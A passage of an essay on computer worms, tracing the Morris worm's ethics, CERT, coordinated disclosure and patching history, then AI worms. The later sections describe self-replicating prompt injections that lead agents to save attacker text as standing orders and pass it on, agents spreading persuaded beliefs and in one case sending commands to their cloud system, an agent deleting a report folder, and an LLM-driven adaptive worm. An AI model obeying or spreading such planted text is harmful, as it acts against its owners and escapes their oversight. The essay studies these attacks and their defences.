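The damage looked slight at some sites. *Happy birthday, Morris Worm!* (Hopkins, 2017) reproduces a news agency story in which a computing director at Iowa State University called the effects there "a slight case of the sniffles". But Seeley lists missed deadlines, lost research time and users who came under suspicion because the worm ran under their names. Managers at one institution were so frightened that they erased every disk that had been online, then restored only data they could verify.

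Those managers may have overreacted, but Spafford thought some such response was unavoidable. The person in charge of an important computer can't take an intruder's word that he was just looking around, because an intruder who had done damage would say the same. The whole system needs checking. If the worm reached 2,000 machines and each took eight hours to check, the work would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years for one person, even if nobody found anything wrong.

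The premise is also weak because it relies on judging the demonstration afterwards. An author has to decide whether to release a program when the harm is still a guess, and Morris badly underestimated it.

### Repairs, and what else followed

Morris's father, a senior government computer security expert, told The New York Times that the worm had "raised the public awareness to a considerable degree" and would probably make people more careful. In 1983 he had compared the creators of viruses to people who steal cars for joyrides. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT published repairs within days, whereas the ftp repair took weeks.

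Something else might have brought the repairs, as the ftp bug suggests. A demonstration also doesn't help owners who can't act on it. Spafford pointed out that many sites had bought complete systems that only the manufacturer could maintain, and couldn't afford special support. He compared forcing such people to upgrade with breaking into a business because it has poor locks. According to a later magazine article reproduced by NIST, the US standards agency, some systems on the Internet and far more outside it were still running the old software.

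A mild outbreak may also be a less effective warning. Neumann wrote the day after the release that people took comfort from how modest attacks had been so far. He feared that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make them take the threat seriously.

Spafford thought the worm's other consequences should count too. More break-ins and network worms had followed since November 1988, perhaps inspired by the publicity, and some sites had restricted access or decided not to join the Internet at all. He considered this a lot of harm for a "favor". Seeley accepted that people had learned a great deal about their weaknesses, but thought they should be grateful to "someone other than the worm's author".

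### The profession's answer

Spafford did not want the ethics to depend on this accounting. He argued that nobody can add up all the effects of a break-in, and certainly not in time to decide whether to commit it. He proposed judging the act by whether it would be sensible if everyone did it. If everyone with a flaw to reveal broke into other people's computers, their owners would spend all their time checking for damage and would never quite trust the results.

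He argued that good results can't justify a wrong, using the example of a government that beheads a hundred smokers on live television and frightens hundreds of thousands of others into quitting. The example is too extreme to tell us much about a prank, since someone could reject the executions and still accept a small wrong for a large benefit. His question about what would happen if everyone did it is more persuasive. He did allow that breaking in might be right if it prevented a greater wrong, such as a patient dying because doctors could not reach their records, but exposing a bug is far less pressing than that.

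The Cornell commission reached a similar conclusion. It called the heightened awareness of security an "accidental by-product" and said that society does not excuse burglary for making people think about locks. It also worried about trust among scholars, who shared computers freely, and did not want them to have to build "walls as high as the sky" against each other.

It is unclear whether Morris raised awareness by accident. The appeal court accepted that he had wanted to expose weak security, and the security expert Steve Bellovin later told reporters the same, but Spafford wrote that the trial testimony did not support this. The commission's comparison with a burglar would hold even if Morris had a good motive, since a burglar might have one too.

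In January 1989 the committee that oversaw the Internet's technical development issued a policy, the Internet Activities Board's *Ethics and the Internet* (1989), also known as RFC 1087. Endorsing the view of an advisory panel at the National Science Foundation, the Board classed five kinds of deliberate activity as unethical:

- seeking unauthorized access to the Internet's resources
- disrupting the intended use of the Internet
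- wasting people's time, network capacity or computing power through such actions
- destroying the integrity of information held on computers
- compromising users' privacy

The Board listed unauthorized access as a violation in itself, so a worm that enters without permission breaks the rule even if it does no damage and reveals something important. The panel's statement, which Reynolds reproduces, did not list unauthorized access, but it condemned both deliberate disruption and disruption "through negligence". The Board separately called negligence in Internet-wide experiments "irresponsible and unacceptable", and Morris would have violated both statements.

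In its policy, the Board told researchers what not to do, but it didn't answer Reed's complaint or give instructions to anyone who had found a flaw and wanted it repaired. It promised to look for ways to make the network more resistant, but warned that security could be expensive and might obstruct the free flow of information.

Spafford wrote in *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a post for CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, that malware authors kept claiming for decades that they were only demonstrating problems, and that the community's response was mixed. He was much milder about Morris himself, telling a reporter, in an article carried by Computerwoche, that the case might have been better treated as a misdemeanour and that Morris, who had been contrite, deserved consideration for a pardon.

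### Coordinated disclosure

In another newsgroup exchange, somebody suggested that experts should publish security problems after a reasonable time, perhaps six months. Torek replied that there was a "bootstrap problem", in which nobody fixes a flaw until there is pressure to fix it, but there is pressure not to disclose the flaw until it is fixed.

Coordinated disclosure, which later became the normal practice, breaks this circle with a deadline. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or group that maintains the software, usually with a proof of concept that works on the finder's own machine. If the vendor is hard to reach, or the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT can pass the report on. The vendor confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree on a date to publish the fix and a description together. If the vendor does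 nothing by the deadline, the finder publishes anyway. CERT usually allows 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

Even if the Santa Cruz administrator wrote to Berkeley about the finger bug as late as the end of June 1988, a 90-day limit would have run out in late September, five weeks before the worm. A working attack attached to the letter would probably have shown Berkeley how serious the bug was. This kind of report removes most of the case for an outbreak, because it gives the vendor the same proof that the flaw is real, and the threat of publication pressures the vendor to act, without anyone touching a stranger's computer.

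But a deadline can't make a vendor write a repair. If the vendor ignores it or has gone out of business, attackers learn from the publication about a hole that users can't close. Some users can switch off the faulty service, but others depend on it. Spafford had already raised this objection in 1990, adding that it was wrong to assume all the "bad guys" knew about every weakness. Even when the vendor does write a repair, users who don't install it remain vulnerable.

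Publishing a flaw in these circumstances may do harm, but unlike releasing a worm, it leaves system owners free to decide how to respond.

### How researchers handle AI worms

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw belongs to one vendor and has a definite fix, which is often not the case with AI worms. In 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto built an experimental worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine it reaches, and it spread through most of a test network. Anyone can download the model, so its developer can't recall or repair the copies people already have. The worm also doesn't depend on a particular flaw, so fixing one doesn't stop it.

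Guan, Blanchard and colleagues had no single vendor to warn about the findings in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, so they took them to several Canadian government bodies before publication and sought guidance from their university. They also described the risks before the paper's introduction.

The worm ran only on an isolated virtual network. The software running the virtual machines limited their connections, so the limits did not depend on the machines under attack.

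**Design.** The team built in features to contain the worm's spread and gave it no tools for covering its tracks. They also left out improvements that would have made it harder to detect, except those needed to show that the threat was credible.

The team withheld the source code, the agent's configuration and the experimental data, and omitted details of the agent's tools and reasoning method from the paper. They planned to release the test environment publicly and to let researchers apply for access to the worm, subject to vetting.

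The experiment got press coverage without infecting anybody, so a warning can evidently reach the newspapers without an outbreak. The New York Times had already covered the work when Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* quoted David Lie calling it a "wake-up call". Lie was not directly involved, but he is a professor at the University of Toronto, so he was not a complete outsider.

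Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a self-replicating prompt for AI email assistants, described it in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) and put their code online. They tested it only on assistants they had set up themselves. They reported it to Google and OpenAI, but said the weakness was in how developers build applications around the models and was not those companies' responsibility. They presented the work as a warning meant to prevent such worms.

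The case for openness is that defenders need something to test against. If a company says its filter stops self-replicating prompts, other people can check this much more easily with a real prompt. Without the code, they must build their own attack or wait for permission, and until then they must take some of the results on trust. Guan and colleagues accept part of this argument, which is why they planned to release the test environment.

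Keeping the worm's code secret was less useful in 1988. Seeley noted that the Morris worm had already "published itself" and that analysts needed only a week to decompile it. Withholding the code can make a real difference when a worm has never left the laboratory, because outsiders have no copy to decompile.

Publishing a self-replicating prompt is awkward because the text itself is the attack, so anyone who can read it can copy it without decompiling anything. Old examples are safer to publish because they may have stopped working when developers updated the model. A new one may be valuable to an attacker, since prompts that spread between recent models are hard to find.

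### What a researcher could do with a self-replicating prompt

None of these positions forbids testing the prompt on agents that the researcher controls. They disagree about releasing it and about publishing the text.

| Position | Release it in the wild? | Publish the working text? |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up-call defence | Yes, if private warnings have failed and little harm seems likely | Yes, since releasing it already does so |
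| Spafford | No, except perhaps to prevent a much greater wrong | Only if it serves a useful purpose and doesn't endanger people who can't protect themselves |
| Internet Activities Board | No, because spreading it would involve unauthorized access | The policy doesn't cover this |
| Coordinated disclosure | No | Yes, once there is a repair or the deadline has passed |
| Guan and colleagues | No | No, but vetted researchers could apply to see it |
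| Cohen, Bitton and Nassi | No | Yes, and tell the companies concerned |

Suppose a researcher reports such a prompt to the maker of an email agent and hears nothing for 90 days. Under the wake-up-call defence, she could then send a mild version to strangers. Under coordinated disclosure, she could publish a description, tell the agent's customers how to limit what it may send, and show journalists the prompt passing between accounts whose owners have agreed. That would prove almost everything about the flaw that an outbreak could. Releasing the prompt would add publicity and a count of the strangers it reached, but she would have no reliable way to keep that number small.

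## Whether the outbreaks led to better defences

People who defend an outbreak as a wake-up call assume that defences improve because of it. To show this in a particular case, they need evidence that defences changed after the outbreak, that people at the time made the change because of the outbreak, and that the change reduced later harm. Reduced harm is the hardest to show, because nobody can count the attacks that a better defence prevented. Without evidence of it, the response to the outbreak may not have made anyone safer.

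### CERT and FIRST

The Morris worm led to a new institution within weeks. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the Defense Department agency that sponsored the early Internet, spent 72 hours answering calls and coordinating the people analyzing the worm. Neither man ever wanted to do it again, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), and Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November, twelve days after the worm's release, a senior DARPA official ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start the team there.

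DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 6 December. GAO described CERT's three main jobs as coordinating the response to emergencies, handling information about vulnerabilities and fixes, and encouraging Internet users to take security seriously. CERT could make recommendations but had no authority over anyone.

According to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of such teams, CERT began with only "a handshake agreement" between DARPA and the institute. By the end of the first week, its director, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the first staff had no experience of computer security, so they answered the telephone, took notes and passed the problem to someone with the right knowledge. By the time GAO reported in 1989, the centre had five people and could call on more than 100 outside specialists. CERT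 expected to depend on DARPA's money for another three to five years, until Internet users valued it enough to find other funding.

The worm was almost certainly the reason. DARPA said in a news release, quoted by Claims Journal, that "the recent events serve as a warning" about relying on computer networks. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) concluded that the department had avoided "a major catastrophe" because of a few talented people and the specific nature of the worm. It recommended acting before a more destructive worm arrived.

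Even without the Morris worm, somebody would probably have founded a centre like CERT before long. Intruders broke into several Internet sites in the same two months, and another large worm followed within a year. The Morris worm may have led to CERT being founded only a year or so earlier, but that still counts as a warning effect.

The evidence that CERT reduced harm is mixed. In October 1989 a worm called WANK, for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", infected computers on networks that used Digital's DECnet system. CERT and a second team at the Department of Energy already existed, but specialists at different sites analyzed the worm separately, and small errors kept them from realizing that they were studying the same one.

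CERT and ten other teams then formed an association in 1990, which became FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, two years later. FIRST says in its own history that the WANK worm showed the need for better coordination. Nine of the eleven founding teams belonged to US government agencies. FIRST was cheap to run. According to NIST's *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993), joining was voluntary, each team paid for its own involvement, and NIST acted as the secretariat. FIRST had 59 members by September 1996, and Claims Journal counted 316 response teams in 69 countries by 2015.

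Much of this growth was a response to human intruders rather than worms. In 1991, after two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers, CERT helped the local computing centre and the Danish police identify and catch them. A team for the Danish research network started that summer. Australia's team started two years later, in response to hackers using computers at three Australian universities.

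The Danish case is good evidence that CERT was useful, though on a small scale. In 2010, Carnegie Mellon University credited CERT with thwarting more than 320,000 incidents. That is about 40 a day since 1988, so many of them were probably minor, and a count of incidents doesn't measure how much harm they would have done. Response teams had existed for eleven years when the ILOVEYOU email worm spread, but GAO's *Information Security* (2000) found that the federal government had been ineffective at detecting it early and warning its own agencies, most of which were affected.

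### Software makers after 1988

The companies that sold Unix computers reacted more slowly than DARPA. GAO heard that several had still not supplied repairs for sendmail and finger more than a month after the Morris worm. Some manufacturers held repairs for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months. Officials at one large company said each flaw needed about twelve patches because they sold several kinds of machine running several versions of Unix. Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

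Intruders exploited the delay almost at once. In October 1988 Berkeley published a patch for a hole in its file transfer program, probably the one Morris had reported. In November and December, intruders used the hole to break into computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Livermore had patched its Berkeley machines, but the manufacturer of its other computers had not yet supplied a patch. Mitre had patched many of its machines, but the intruders found one it had missed.

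The worm did more for research. Spafford told Computerwoche that his advisers had seen no future in applied computer security until the worm made many people realize that networked machines needed a different kind of protection than mainframes did. That did not help Livermore in December, but it may have mattered a great deal in the long run.

### Who repaired OpenSSL

Even when a developer releases a fix promptly, somebody has to install it. On 30 July 2002 the OpenSSL project announced several flaws in its software, which many websites use to encrypt their connections, and released fixes the same day. The worst flaw let an attacker take over a web server because OpenSSL never checked that one part of an incoming message would fit in the eight bytes set aside for it.

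Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, measured how quickly people installed the repair. He found secure websites by searching Google for thousands of random dictionary words, and had a sample of 891 servers after dropping the machines of two administrators who complained. He then regularly sent each server a message that was one byte too long. Repaired servers rejected the message, while vulnerable ones accepted it, and the extra byte happened to land where it did no harm.

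On 13 September, while he was still testing, somebody discovered a worm called Slapper that used the same flaw. It took over servers and connected them into a network that its operator could use to attack other sites.

| Time | Share of servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| One week after the announcement | 77% |
| Two weeks | Just over two-thirds |
| 27 days | 60% |
| 45 days, when Slapper appeared | Almost 60% |
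| Projected level after the response to Slapper | About a third |

Repairs had nearly stopped three weeks after the announcement, so the second wave of repairs is hard to explain without the worm. It covered about a quarter of the sample, or more than 200 servers. Rescorla followed the same machines before and after the worm, and few other cases give such clear evidence of a warning effect. He inferred that there were three groups of about equal size: people who act when they hear of a flaw, people who wait until an attack is circulating, and people who do nothing. In November he told Lemos, for *Security holes aren't being filled* (2002), that three in ten of the flawed systems were still vulnerable.

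Waiting to install a repair can be reasonable. OpenSSL's first repair contained a new fault that let attackers crash a server, and its developers needed two more versions to fix it. Some administrators may also have misunderstood the problem, because more than 90% of the notices from software suppliers did not make clear that only servers offering an obsolete version of the encryption protocol were at risk. Administrators could have protected their servers by turning off that version in a settings file, without installing anything, but hardly anyone did.

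Repair rates also depended on who ran the server. After 27 days, 71% of the servers in the smallest groups, with one to four machines on the same network, were still vulnerable. At Verio, a large hosting company, the figure was 15%. Alabanza, another hosting company, repaired none of its servers until Slapper appeared, then repaired them all. Large operators had some of MySpace's advantage, since one decision could protect many customers.

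Slapper was not harmless, so we can't tell from the study whether the same people would have patched their servers after a harmless worm. They might have, if they were waiting only for proof that an attack worked. But about a third of the servers stayed vulnerable even while a hostile worm was spreading, and their owners needed patches that installed automatically.

### Microsoft's reforms

Most of the big worms of the early 2000s targeted Microsoft's software, and the company changed its practices in several steps. In January 2002, after Code Red and Nimda had spread through its web server software, Bill Gates sent staff a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features, but this did not make the software customers already had any safer.

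Slammer arrived a year later. It infected most of its victims within ten minutes, which left no time to install a patch. Microsoft had published one six months earlier, but many customers had not applied it. Some people took this as proof that Microsoft's approach to patching had failed. *We Dont Need No Stinkin Patches!* (Seltzer, 2003) dismissed that claim as irrational, but Microsoft evidently saw some merit in it, because it changed its approach that October.

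In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) say that Microsoft introduced regular patches in 2003 explicitly in response to major worm attacks. Most patches then came out on a fixed day each month, so companies could plan time to test and install them. In 2004 Microsoft made automatic updating the default in Windows XP, and the share of users who were up to date reportedly rose from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti take these figures from earlier sources and don't explain how they were measured, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. A large rise is plausible, though, because the change reached people who would never have installed a patch themselves.

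Automatic updating created problems of its own. The 2004 service pack was incompatible with many existing programs, and Directions on Microsoft (2004) reported that Microsoft was offering organizations a way to postpone it. In *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?*, Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues describe how administrators still have to weigh the need for a patch against the risk that it will break a working system.

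Patches did little against worms that spread by email, since those mostly depended on people opening attachments. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a mail filter that, by its own account, was stopping more than 90% of unwanted mail a year later. Suppose an infected computer mails a worm to 50 people and one in ten opens it, so each infection causes five more (R is 5). A filter that stops 90% of the copies cuts R to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. Filters may catch less of a new worm than of ordinary spam, but they can stop an outbreak without catching every copy, as long as they bring R below 1.

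### The fall in major worms

If these reforms worked, large outbreaks should have become less common. Halstead and Righetti looked for this decline in a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, which covers 1998 to 2023. It includes attacks that affected a significant number of companies and had at least one public estimate of more than $800 million in damage. Of the 21 attacks, 17 were worms. Thirteen of the worms came between 1999 and 2004, and only four in the next 19 years: Storm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

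The damage figures are unreliable. The dataset lists the SoBig worm at $65 billion and MyDoom at $67 billion, which Halstead and Righetti consider large overestimates, and Johansmeyer also has doubts about the figures. The original sources are often news sites, company blogs and consultancies. They don't explain their methods, and some had an interest in high numbers.

Halstead and Righetti still think the fall is real. They found no reason why the exaggeration should have grown or shrunk over time, so they treat the dataset as weak evidence of a downward trend. However, a worm enters the dataset only if somebody publishes a large estimate for it. If consultants and journalists lost interest in worms after 2005, the count would fall even if worms kept appearing. Infection counts make this somewhat less worrying, because several of the early worms infected more than a million systems, and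 an outbreak of that size would be hard to miss in any decade.

There is also evidence that worms became harder to write. Halstead and Righetti cite a study by Calleja and colleagues, which estimated that the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. The ILOVEYOU worm took about two person-weeks. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a year of work by someone with a state hacker's skills. Some of that increase must have happened because malware does more, rather than because defences are harder to beat.

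Attackers' motives changed as well. Conficker infected about ten million systems in 2008, four years after automatic updating became the default, so large outbreaks were still possible. But the criminal group behind Conficker never used it for a major attack, because the worm had attracted too much attention. Attackers who want money have good reason to avoid making their worms famous, which would reduce the number of outbreaks even if defences had stayed the same.

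The last two worms in the dataset, WannaCry and NotPetya, both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that were leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many of WannaCry's victims had not installed it when the worm spread in May. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and say these may be the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Better defences probably stopped most amateurs from launching large worms, but it is much less certain that they reduced the total damage.

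### The same kinds of flaw

Faster patching shortens the life of each flaw but does not stop programmers from making the same mistake again. In 1988 the Morris worm got in through finger by sending a request whose length the program did not check, a flaw called a buffer overflow. Code Red used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server in 2001, Slapper used the one in OpenSSL in 2002, and Slammer used another in Microsoft's database software in 2003. OpenSSL's developers made the mistake even though they were writing security software and the Morris worm had made this kind of flaw famous among programmers. They fixed it with a simple check on the length of the data.

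Cross-site scripting, the flaw behind the Samy worm, has also persisted. It ranked first in both 2024 and 2025 on Mitre's annual list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness. Out-of-bounds writes, the broader class that includes the finger flaw, ranked second in 2024.

The list ranks types of flaw by how many of each people report and how serious they are. It shows that two decades of warnings about cross-site scripting have not made it rare. It doesn't show that a typical site is as weak as MySpace was, because a type can rank high if researchers look for it, or because there are so many more websites than in 2005. Pethia, who was still running CERT in 2015, complained to Claims Journal that people did not engineer software and devices to withstand constant attack.

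### Cheap responses and expensive ones

To some extent, harmless outbreaks led to new institutions, while companies changed their products after harmful ones. CERT was set up after a worm that destroyed nothing. Microsoft made its main reforms after several years of worms that had wasted a great deal of its customers' time and money. Similarly, MySpace fixed one flaw after the harmless Samy worm but added a new filter after a 2006 worm that collected passwords.

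However, the evidence that outbreaks led to new institutions comes almost entirely from the Morris worm. The Samy worm didn't lead to an organization like CERT, perhaps because MySpace could handle the emergency alone. No single organization could do that in 1988, so the need for a coordinator was obvious to everyone who had spent the night on the telephone. The Morris worm was also only barely harmless, and a less disruptive one might not have persuaded DARPA to act.

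The worms that led Microsoft to make its products more secure were costly, but most were not destructive. Only four of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's dataset damaged data on a large scale or could have done so. Slammer and Sasser had no destructive payload. A company under pressure from its customers has to care about their losses, whether those come from deleted files or from a week of cleaning up.

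Money probably explains more of the difference than harmlessness does. CERT began with an informal agreement and a few part-time staff, while a single patch could cost a manufacturer millions. Slayton and Clarke point out that buyers can't easily judge how secure a product is, so its maker gains little by spending more on security. A worm that does expensive damage changes this for a while, because customers can see what the weakness cost them and have much more reason to complain than after a harmless one.

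Slayton and Clarke also suggest that people founded response teams to keep an insecure network running, because by the late 1980s the Internet's design, which relied on trust, was built into too many machines to change easily. On this view, CERT was partly a substitute for safer products and may even have reduced the pressure on manufacturers to make them. That is possible, but CERT's duties included helping manufacturers repair flaws, so it probably did more to speed up repairs than to excuse delays.

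Microsoft's experience with Word allows a closer comparison, because the same company faced a harmless exploit and then more damaging ones. After the Concept virus of 1995, Microsoft added a warning when someone opened a document containing macros, but users could click past it. In 1999 the Melissa worm used Word macros to mail itself to people's contacts and infected about 100,000 systems. The email traffic it generated caused the damage. A year later ILOVEYOU spread as an email attachment that people again had to open. It infected about 50 million systems and corrupted users' documents.

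## How attacks spread between AI agents, and how that differs from a computer worm

ILOVEYOU relied on people to open it, but an AI agent that manages someone's email opens every message itself. It may also be able to send replies, save files and run commands without asking anyone.

People use the term "AI worm" both for text that agents pass to one another and for a program that uses a language model to break into computers. The text, a self-replicating prompt, does nothing until an agent reads it, so by Spafford's definitions it is closer to a virus. The program breaks in by itself and installs a full copy, as the Morris worm did, so it is a worm in the strict sense. Guan and colleagues, the Toronto-led team, call their program an adaptive worm.

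### Self-replicating prompts

Somebody puts the prompt where an agent will read it, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The agent copies the prompt into something it writes, and the next agent to read that text does the same. Nobody has to break into a computer, because the agents already have permission to read and write in these places.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi named their 2024 prompt Morris II, after the 1988 worm. It spread between simple email assistants that looked up old messages before drafting a reply. If an assistant found the infected message, it could copy the prompt into its reply. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker gained no lasting control, because the infection ended once the assistant stopped looking up that message.

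*Prompt Infection* (2024) simulated societies of agents. The number of infected agents followed a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then levels off as uninfected agents run out. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, was not inherently safer than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an infection could last in software that people use. They chose OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files that it reads whenever it starts and can edit. If an attacker gets the agent to add something to those files, the agent will treat the addition as its owner's orders from then on.

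The experiment consisted of 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using five language models. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the attacker's text, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and passed the text on during ordinary conversation. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Repeated attempts made success more likely. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three. The agents never removed the text themselves, and in all 90 further trials it was still there after five restarts.

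Success depended heavily on how the text reached the agent. Text in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web page. Add-ons and web pages also spread the infection further, because every victim fetched the same original. When agents had to write the text out themselves, it became vaguer as it spread, and the chains of infection lasted an average of three steps out of a possible five.

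After some changes, the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately written program, 57% of the time. The closest equivalent attack on OpenClaw worked 91% of the time with the same model.

### Which defences stopped the spread

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding written safety rules, taken from advice that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% on the four models in these tests. The strictest rules, which barred the agent from changing its own files at a stranger's request, cut the rate to 37%. In many of the failures, the agent had read the rule and the attacker's text in the same file and given them equal authority.

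They also tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls. One limits the commands an agent may run. The other, sandboxing, runs the agent's tools in a temporary container, so any changes to the agent's standing instructions disappear when the session ends.

| Defence | Agent saves the text | Attacker's command runs | Agent passes the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
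| Sandboxing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting the commands agents could run prevented the damage but hardly slowed the spread. Zhang and colleagues call these infected agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their owners see nothing wrong, so they have little reason to look for the infection, which could do harm as soon as they relax the limits.

Sandboxing worked every time, but hardly anyone seems to use it. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had it switched on. Most of the files were templates or backups, and people who publish their settings may not be typical, so some owners probably do use it. Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login, which controls who can use the agent but not what the agent reads.

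Zhang and colleagues also projected the spread among 40,000 agents if each infected agent met five others per round. If owners cleaned up one infection in twenty each round, 95% to 97% of agents would eventually be carrying the text at any one time. Even if owners cleaned up half of infections each round, 37% to 58% would be.

These projections depend heavily on p, the chance that a contact succeeds. Early in an outbreak, each infected agent becomes 1 + 5p infected agents after a round, and if owners clean up half of them, (1 + 5p) ÷ 2 remain. The outbreak shrinks if that number is less than one, so p must be below 20%. If owners clean up only one in twenty, p must be below about 1%. Outside the laboratory, p is probably well under 63%, because real channels are full of other messages and people may notice a strange request. We can't tell from the trials whether it is under 20%.

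### Mind viruses and a short warning

In *Mind Viruses*, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested whether agents would spread an idea because another agent had persuaded them to adopt it. In one set-up, six agents shared a programming job. The researchers gave one of them a cause to promote and allowed it only to send direct messages.

Harmless causes spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, a group of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale welfare, began writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even on Gemini 3 Flash, an agent took the most serious action, sending commands to the cloud system it was running on, in only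 one of 20 trials.

The other set-up was closer to a large network of strangers. Agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. Many ideas changed over as many as ten meetings. A message about America's technological dominance turned into one about the Linux software the agents ran on. In some chains the original idea faded, but agents passed on what was left just as readily.

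Texts that told agents to take a particular action changed less, because agents usually copied them word for word. All four that the researchers tested, ranging from a cryptocurrency advertisement to an order to delete the user's files, spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Infected agents that saved the text among their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that saved it elsewhere. Since 88% saved it among their instructions, the overall rate was about 50%. Under the 1/p rule, such a text should spread if each agent meets more than about two others.

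Stronger models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy but was about as likely as Claude Haiku 4.5 to pass on these texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers put a text directly into its standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the target agents' standing instructions, warning them about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". The spread stopped completely, and attempts to develop new texts to evade the warning failed. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the infecting text.

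The warning worked much better than the written rules Zhang and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that it described self-spreading text directly, while their rules dealt with untrusted content and changes to files. The two studies also used mostly different models, and *Mind Viruses* did not test infection through add-ons, the route that most often got past the strictest rules. A warning is easy to add, but relying on it alone would be risky.

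The text also spread less easily among agents that had work to do, mostly because infected agents got distracted and did not pass it on. On an imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, the researchers could not get any ordinary text to spread. They concluded that mind viruses are a "real but currently limited risk".

### OpenAI's disclosure

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, the attacking model it uses in training, had found self-replicating prompts that worked on OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. GPT-Red found the prompts in simulated tasks with email, files and the workplace messaging service Slack. The Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5, and the others on experimental versions of a smaller model. In one test the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack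 into a file.

OpenAI's examples are weaker evidence of spread than the chains in *AgentWorm*, because they show one agent copying the text but not a second agent becoming infected. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen no sign of such attacks in real incidents. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals, before any known outbreak, so that future models will face these attacks during training.

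### Adaptive worms

An adaptive worm has to break into each machine. A copy of Guan and colleagues' prototype examines a computer it can reach over the network, and a language model plans an attack. The copy tries it, and the model uses the result to plan the next attempt. When an attempt succeeds, the worm installs a new copy, which starts looking for its own targets. Machines with a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model also run it for copies on weaker devices, such as cameras.

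The team's test network contained Linux and Windows computers and smaller devices. The prototype used publicly known flaws and common mistakes such as reused passwords, and it reached half the network in about five days. That is far slower than Slammer's ten minutes, because it has to query its model hundreds of times for each target. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the delay.

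The test network was easy to attack because the team had given the machines weaknesses that are common in companies and had not divided the network into sections. Guan and colleagues call the undivided network a worst case and say that even basic divisions would substantially limit the worm. The prototype also left clear traces that security software could look for. On the other hand, most real attacks use known weaknesses too, and the team did not use the newest or most powerful models. The experiment is good evidence that a freely available model can run the whole cycle of infection, but weak evidence of how far such a worm would get in a well-defended company.

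### Whether one patch ends the outbreak

The Morris worm could enter machines in four ways, so sites that repaired only sendmail were infected again. An adaptive worm makes this problem worse because it can look for another way into the same machines. Suppose a worm has a reproduction number of 3 and makes a third of its infections through each of three flaws. If everyone repairs one flaw, an ordinary worm's reproduction number falls to 2, but an adaptive worm's may fall by less.

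An adaptive worm can also add new attacks. Guan and colleagues' prototype could exploit newly published flaws within hours. In Rescorla's OpenSSL study, most of the servers were still unpatched weeks after the flaw was announced. Patches still help, since each one leaves the worm fewer ways in, but administrators would have to install them much faster.

Self-replicating prompts exploit the way models follow instructions, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct. The closest equivalent to a patch is a change to the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to turn sandboxing on by default, which could protect many owners at once, as automatic updating did for Windows users. But owners may resist inconvenient controls. One OpenClaw user complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and downgraded the software.

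### Whether a provider can cut off infected agents

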